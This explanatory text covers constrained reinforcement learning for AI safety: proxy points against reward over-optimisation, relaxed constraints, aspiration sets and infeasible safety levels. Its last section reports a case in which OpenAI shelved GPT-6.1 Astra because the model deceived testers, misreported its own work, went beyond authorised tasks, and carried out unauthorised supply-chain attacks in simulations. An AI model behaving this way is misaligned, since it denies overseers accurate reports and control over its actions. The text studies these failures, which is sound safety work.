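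The experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One score, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched the wording of the real reply. The other measured how often the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. The average of six other automatic measures, three of wording and three of variety, stood in for quality.

Training the model to maximise either score alone first raised quality and then lowered it. A surface fitted to predict quality from both scores had a different peak from the two found separately, and using this joint peak as the pair of levels gave better results. A developer with several learned scores may therefore choose poor levels by studying each score separately.

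The main experiment kept the model as close as possible to the original while requiring scores of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. One version treated these figures as minimums, and another required the scores to equal them. After 128,000 training steps, averaged over five runs, both versions produced higher quality than training with fixed weights tuned over ten runs, and the equality version did slightly better. With minimums alone, the intent score kept rising past its proxy point, because a minimum doesn't limit how high a score can go.

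Setting the minimum levels 10% lower sped up early progress but reduced final quality. Setting them 10% higher also reduced quality, because training pushed the scores beyond the point where they were useful.

Moskovitz and colleagues chose a quality measure so that it would rise and then fall as the two scores increased, and did not intend it to represent human preferences. The experiment is good evidence that a proxy point, once found, makes a good level. It doesn't show where such points lie when people judge the answers, or how easy they are to find.

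Finding a suitable minimum level requires repeated access to the true measure of quality. The researchers reduced the number of training runs with a search that checked quality and adjusted the levels during a single run of 256,000 steps. This worked well, although one search ended at a local optimum, and they caution that the range of attainable levels was small enough that a starting guess could be good by luck.

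*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later reimplemented the method as a baseline, using a reward model based on a large language model and a separate "gold" model as the judge. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats over-optimisation as a central concern and recommends evaluating the final system with human judgements not used in training.

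### Leaving the level open

A developer who cannot settle on a level in advance can prepare for several. *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2022) presents LP3, which treats the reward and the costs as separate objectives and learns which weighting of them meets the constraints. The ordinary multiplier method is a special case of LP3. Another version learns a set of policies that satisfy the constraints, for use when nobody knows the exact limit beforehand. In the assistants example, this set might contain the best mixtures for every level from 85 to 99, and the developer could pick one once her regulator had decided. Gu and colleagues report that their method, mentioned earlier, balanced reward and safety violations better than LP3 on simulated robots.

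Alternatively, the algorithm can adjust the level itself. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, start from a stated level d and allow a relaxation u, at a cost h(u) that the user defines. In the notation used here, the problem becomes

maximise J0(π) − h(u), subject to J1(π) ≥ d − u and u ≥ 0.

The best relaxation u is where the slope of the penalty h equals the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, because relaxing slightly more would then add as much penalty as it gained in the objective. If the developer sets h(u) = u², the slope is 2u, so the best u is half the multiplier.

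| Stated level | Relaxation u | Level used | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.67 | 89.33 | 77.6 |
| 99 | 3.75 | 95.25 | 68.1 |
| 100 | 3.75 | 96.25 | 60.6 |

The algorithm hardly changes the minimum safety level of 90, where more safety reduces the main objective only slightly, but it lowers the level of 99 by almost four points. It also finds a policy when the level is set to 100, even though no policy meets that level.

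If the algorithm always uses the best u for the current λ, then u = λ/2, and the multiplier update becomes

new λ = max(0, λ + η(d − J1(π)) − ηλ/2).

The last term removes a fixed share of λ in every round. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) compares this to weight decay, a standard way of keeping a network's parameters small, and notes that it steadies the multipliers. The term also has the same form as the damping Müller and colleagues used against oscillation.

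Capping the multiplier relaxes constraints too. With a cap of 5, the algorithm still meets a level of 90, which needs a multiplier of only 1.33. With a level of 99 it returns B, because selecting C would need a multiplier above 5. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) analyses such caps for requirements on individual data points and finds that they tend to relax only a limited number of those requirements. A developer who caps λ just to keep training stable therefore also limits how much of the main objective she will give up for each unit of safety, perhaps without realising it.

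Hounie and colleagues tested relaxation on image classifiers trained across many clients, each with its own data. The constraint was that no client's loss should exceed the average by more than a small amount. They compared clients of equal rank under the two methods and found that relaxing the constraint raised accuracy for 92% of clients on the Fashion-MNIST dataset. The largest gain was 4.8 percentage points and the largest drop was 23.3. In a second set of experiments, the classifiers had to recognise digits after rotation, shifting or scaling. Relaxation gave higher accuracy than either strict constraints or no constraints on all five versions of the data, but it beat the better of the two by less than a percentage point.

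The second result shows the benefit of relaxing requirements that are only guesses about what will help, but the first shows why a developer should hesitate to relax protections in the same way. The algorithm relaxed requirements most for clients with more examples from the rarer classes, because serving them well reduced the others' performance most. In the medicine example, unsafe answers added 30 points of helpfulness on medicines and 5 on other subjects. If the developer set a minimum safety level for each subject and relaxed each one according to how much helpfulness that would add, she would give up the most safety on medicines.

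*Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2023) extends the idea to policies that act step by step. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies it to fine-tuning language models with a requirement on every training example. It uses relaxation rather than a chance constraint because a chance constraint doesn't limit the size of violations. In all these methods the user still has to choose h, which means saying how bad each shortfall would be instead of guessing the right level.

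### Asking for a range instead of a maximum

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) remove the primary objective. The user specifies a convex set of expected totals, called an aspiration set, and any policy whose expected totals fall inside it is acceptable. In their example, a shopper wants ten pieces of fruit, in any combination of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each.

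For the assistants, the developer might ask for S between 90 and 95 and H between 70 and 75. B and D both qualify, as does a mixture of one fifth A and four fifths B. The solution of the constrained problem does not, because its H of 76.7 is above the range. The reason for setting an upper limit on H is similar to the one for stopping at a proxy point: if the helpfulness score has errors, the policy with the highest score is especially likely to exploit them.

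The algorithm works forward from the starting state. For each action, it estimates which expected totals are still attainable afterwards and gives each possible next state a target set. It chooses these targets so that their average stays inside the original set. If the preferred action would move the average too far in one direction, the algorithm randomises between that action and others that move it back. With two measures, it needs only three suitable reference policies to estimate what is attainable. A, B and C would work for the assistants.

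Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals then lie in the aspiration set, provided some policy can achieve expected totals in that set. The proof assumes a known model with finitely many states, in which the system never returns to a state it has left. The guarantee covers only averages, so single runs can fall outside the set. It also applies to the measures as defined, which may not capture what the user wants.

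Many policies usually satisfy the same aspiration, and the researchers propose using this freedom to make the system more cautious. It could prefer actions that keep the outcome predictable, resemble what people normally do, or avoid states from which a malfunction could cause great disorder. They advise against maximising these criteria too, and suggest using them only to make some actions more likely. Their main numerical experiments tested how quickly the algorithm finds its reference policies, so whether the resulting behaviour is safer is still unknown.

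### What happens when no policy meets the level

Suppose the developer requires S ≥ 99.5. No policy meets this, so the shortfall is at least 0.5 in every round, and with a step size of 0.1 the multiplier λ rises by at least 0.05 a round. Once λ passes 7.5, the algorithm selects C in every round, and λ grows without limit. After 1,000 more rounds it is above 57. If she then lowers the level to 95, λ falls by only 0.4 a round, so the algorithm keeps selecting C for about 125 rounds.

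A huge multiplier can also disrupt a neural network's learning. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) explains that many common training methods are sensitive to large swings in the values they estimate. Moskovitz and colleagues found that their search for levels could waste most of a run on levels that were very hard or impossible to reach. They solved this by limiting each attempt to an eighth of the training steps.

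The multiplier λ rises early in training even when the level is reachable, because the policy hasn't yet learned to meet it, so a rising λ doesn't prove that the problem is infeasible. A shortfall that stops shrinking while λ keeps growing is stronger evidence of infeasibility. To check, the developer can train for safety alone. If that run also falls short, either the level is out of reach for this kind of model or the training method is too weak to reach it. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) notes that the effect of changing a level depends on the model, data and learning algorithm in ways that are hard to predict.

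The right response depends on why no policy was found. If a safety test returned "no solution found" because it had too few answers, more data may be enough. With a minimum level of 90, an observed score of 92 fails on 1,000 answers, but the same score would pass on about 3,750. Whoever runs the new test should fix its size in advance, since adding answers until the assistant passes would invalidate the stated error probability δ.

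If no available policy meets the level, she can enlarge the set of policies. For example, no single version has both H ≥ 75 and S ≥ 90, but a mixture of A and B does. She could also train a larger model, add a filter, or let the assistant pass difficult questions to a person.

Keeping the old policy while she works on this is safe only if the old policy is itself safe. If the system in service has S = 80 and the rejected candidate has S = 88, rejecting the candidate leaves users worse off. She might do better to lower the level openly and state that the candidate misses the original requirement but improves on what people already use. The stated level makes the concession visible, and the curve of the best objective value against the minimum level shows what she gained by it.

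### A model that fell short

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model fell short of the company's standard (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without asking first.

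According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work. OpenAI thus treated both as requirements, and greater persistence did not make up for missing them.

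The reports describe no formal constrained test. They give no numerical minimum, confidence parameter or number of test cases, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short, or whether the minimum was a fixed level or the performance of the older GPT-6 Astra. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains, according to Mint. When OpenAI announced its decision, a spokesperson said that other models were in development and would be released soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.
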